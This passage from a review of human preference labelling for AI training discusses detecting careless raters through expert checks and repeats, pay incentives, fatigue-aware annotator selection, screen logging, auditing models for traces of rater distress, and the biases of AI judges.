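$$P(\text{match expert}) = \frac{1 + c\,\eta}{2}, \qquad P(\text{match self}) = \frac{1 + (1-\delta)\,\eta}{2}$$

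Here $c$ measures how strongly careful raters and the expert lean the same way, and $\delta$ measures how much a careful rater wavers. For pairs on which careful raters and the expert each choose Response A 70% of the time, $c$ is 0.16. A rater who is always careful will match the expert on 58% of these pairs, and one who guesses on a fifth of them will match on 56.4%, so an expert check barely distinguishes the two. If $\delta$ is 0.1, however, the careful rater will repeat 95% of their own labels and the guesser only 86%.

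The researchers calculate from existing preference data that, even under optimistic assumptions, an expert would have to check between 100 and 500 items per rater on three of four datasets. For a rater who labels 1,000 pairs a week, the expert could have to recheck several hundred every week, and hiring the expert to do the labelling instead might make as much sense.

The case for repeats depends on $\delta$ being small, but the little evidence on preference labels suggests it isn't. In the experiment where people compared the same answers again after three days, they gave the same label 68% of the time. If they were careful throughout, $\delta$ was 0.64. At that value, a careful rater would repeat 68% of labels, and one who guesses on a fifth of the items would repeat 64.4%. Separating the two by two standard errors would take about 700 repeats, compared with about 60 when $\delta$ is 0.1.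 Repeats may still work better than expert checks on close pairs, but neither is cheap.

The paper then considers how to pay raters based on such checks. A company could offer a fixed bonus for passing a threshold, or pay in proportion to the rater's average result. Both work less well than if the company could observe care directly. Quadrupling the number of checks cuts this shortfall to about a quarter with proportional pay, and to slightly under half with a fixed bonus. These results are theoretical, and the paper includes no trial on working raters. They also assume that raters choose how much care to take, which fits boredom better than exhaustion, because a bonus may persuade a bored rater to read more closely but an exhausted one may be unable to.

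### Software that tracks mood, fatigue or reading

A 2025 master's thesis, *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning*, tests a program that uses people's past accuracy, mood and fatigue to decide who should label each item. The raters were simulated, and the tasks were standard classification problems such as recognising handwritten digits, not preference comparisons. The simulated raters start to tire after 50 labels within two consecutive work periods and tire further with every 20 after that. Each extra point of mood on a ten-point scale raises their accuracy by 6%.

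The thesis reports that the program reduced labelling errors, with smaller gains in the accuracy of the trained model. But the simulation assumes that tired and unhappy raters make more mistakes, so a program that avoids them should do better. The result shows that the method can work if the assumptions are right, but it is not evidence about real fatigue. The program would also be hard to use for preference labels. It relies on each rater's past accuracy, which has no clear meaning for matters of taste, and raters who lose work when they report a bad mood will soon stop reporting one.

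Logging what raters do on the screen avoids that problem. The software used by He and colleagues recorded mouse movements, clicks, scrolling and pauses. The researchers wanted to simulate individual raters, not detect fatigue, so they gave language models a few examples of a person's past judgements and asked them to predict new ones. The predictions matched raters' choices (one response, the other or neither) at these average rates:

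| Examples included | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Judgements only | 48.9% | 50.1% |
| Judgements and screen logs | 45.7% | 49.2% |
| Judgements and the rater's spoken reasons | 50.5% | 53.7% |

The logs made the predictions slightly worse. He and colleagues think this may be because they supplied long lists of raw events, and that summaries such as reading time or the number of rereads might work better. Those summaries are also the natural place to look for fatigue. If a rater scrolls to the end of every long response in the morning but stops halfway by late afternoon, the log would record the change even if the labels looked normal. Nobody seems to have tested this on preference raters. It would also be fairly intrusive surveillance, and He and colleagues say that any use of such logs should involve consent and human oversight.

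### Auditing the finished model

Outsiders usually have no access to rater logs, so Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose looking for traces of raters' distress in what a model writes. Their protocol uses 200 prompts, 50 each on trauma, loneliness, neutral topics and situations on the border between emotional support and a safety refusal. Each model answers every prompt at least five times with a fixed system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), and again without one.

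Software would then measure the style of the answers. One measure compares the number of sentences that validate the user's feelings, $V$, with the number that redirect the user towards advice or help, $R$:

$$\text{VRR} = \frac{V+1}{R+1}$$

An answer with four validating sentences and one redirecting sentence scores 2.5, while one with a single validating sentence and three redirecting sentences scores 0.5. Other measures record how early validation appears, how closely the answer mirrors the user's emotional words, and how often the model refuses. For the prompts about trauma and loneliness, the protocol also compares the models' answers with people's replies on peer-support forums.

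The proposed pilot would apply this to three successive versions of Tulu 3, an openly released model, but has no results yet. It could not test the effect of human distress, because GPT-4o, not people, rated the new comparisons used in preference training. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk recognise this, and plan the pilot to check whether their measures are reliable and can detect a change in style after preference training.

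Their suggestions for developers who have the logs are more direct. Timestamps show how long a session has lasted and how long a rater paused between judgements, and the prompts show how much distressing material the rater has just read. A developer could test whether preferences drift with these timings or with exposure to distressing material, after allowing for changes in topic, model and instructions. If they don't, the distress hypothesis becomes less likely. This test would provide much stronger evidence than any pattern in a model's prose.

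### Replacing raters with AI judges

AI feedback avoids the effects of fatigue, hunger and time of day, but order and wording still affect it. In the tests described earlier, some AI judges picked the same position both before and after the two responses were swapped for up to 53% of pairs, and language models labelled tweets less consistently when the layout changed. Eckman and colleagues also warn that language models share human biases, including a preference for the first option.

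These effects are easier to control in a model than in a person. A developer can show an AI judge every pair in both orders and under several wordings, with no memory of earlier comparisons. If the verdict changes with the order, the developer can record a tie. Human annotators would remember some of the pairs and would have to be paid for each repeated comparison.

Errors that depend on the content are harder to remove. An AI judge biased toward long lists will favor them in either slot. A thousand labels from one model also share the same biases, whereas a thousand people differ somewhat in taste and mood, so in terms of the design effect, the model's labels are closer to one rater's opinion than to a thousand. A new version of the model may also judge differently, so replacing the judge halfway through a project can cause a sudden shift across the whole dataset.

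AI judges also don't yet predict individual people's judgements well. Without examples of a person's past judgements, the models that He and colleagues tested matched individual raters' three-way choices 45% of the time for harmlessness and 50% for helpfulness, compared with 33% by chance. In the best setup the researchers recommend, the rates rose to 58% and 56%. The models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, are much weaker than the best available at the end of 2026, so current ones may do better. But even a perfect judge could not fully match raters who contradict themselves, and unless the raters judge the same items again, nobody can tell how many of the mismatches this explains.

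An AI judge may also have been trained on labels from tired or distressed raters. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that a style in the judge's own answers could enter its preference labels and pass to the next model without any human rater. Tulu 3 is a possible case, since GPT-4o both wrote some of its training examples and judged its comparisons.

Some developers may prefer a compromise in which a model suggests each label and a person confirms it. Eckman and colleagues warn that this can lead people to defer to the model. They describe an experiment in which raters checked figures that an AI had extracted from company emissions tables. In one example, the AI gave 523 where the table had 533. A rater has to look carefully to catch that error but can accept it with one click, so alertness could matter more here than when raters choose labels themselves.
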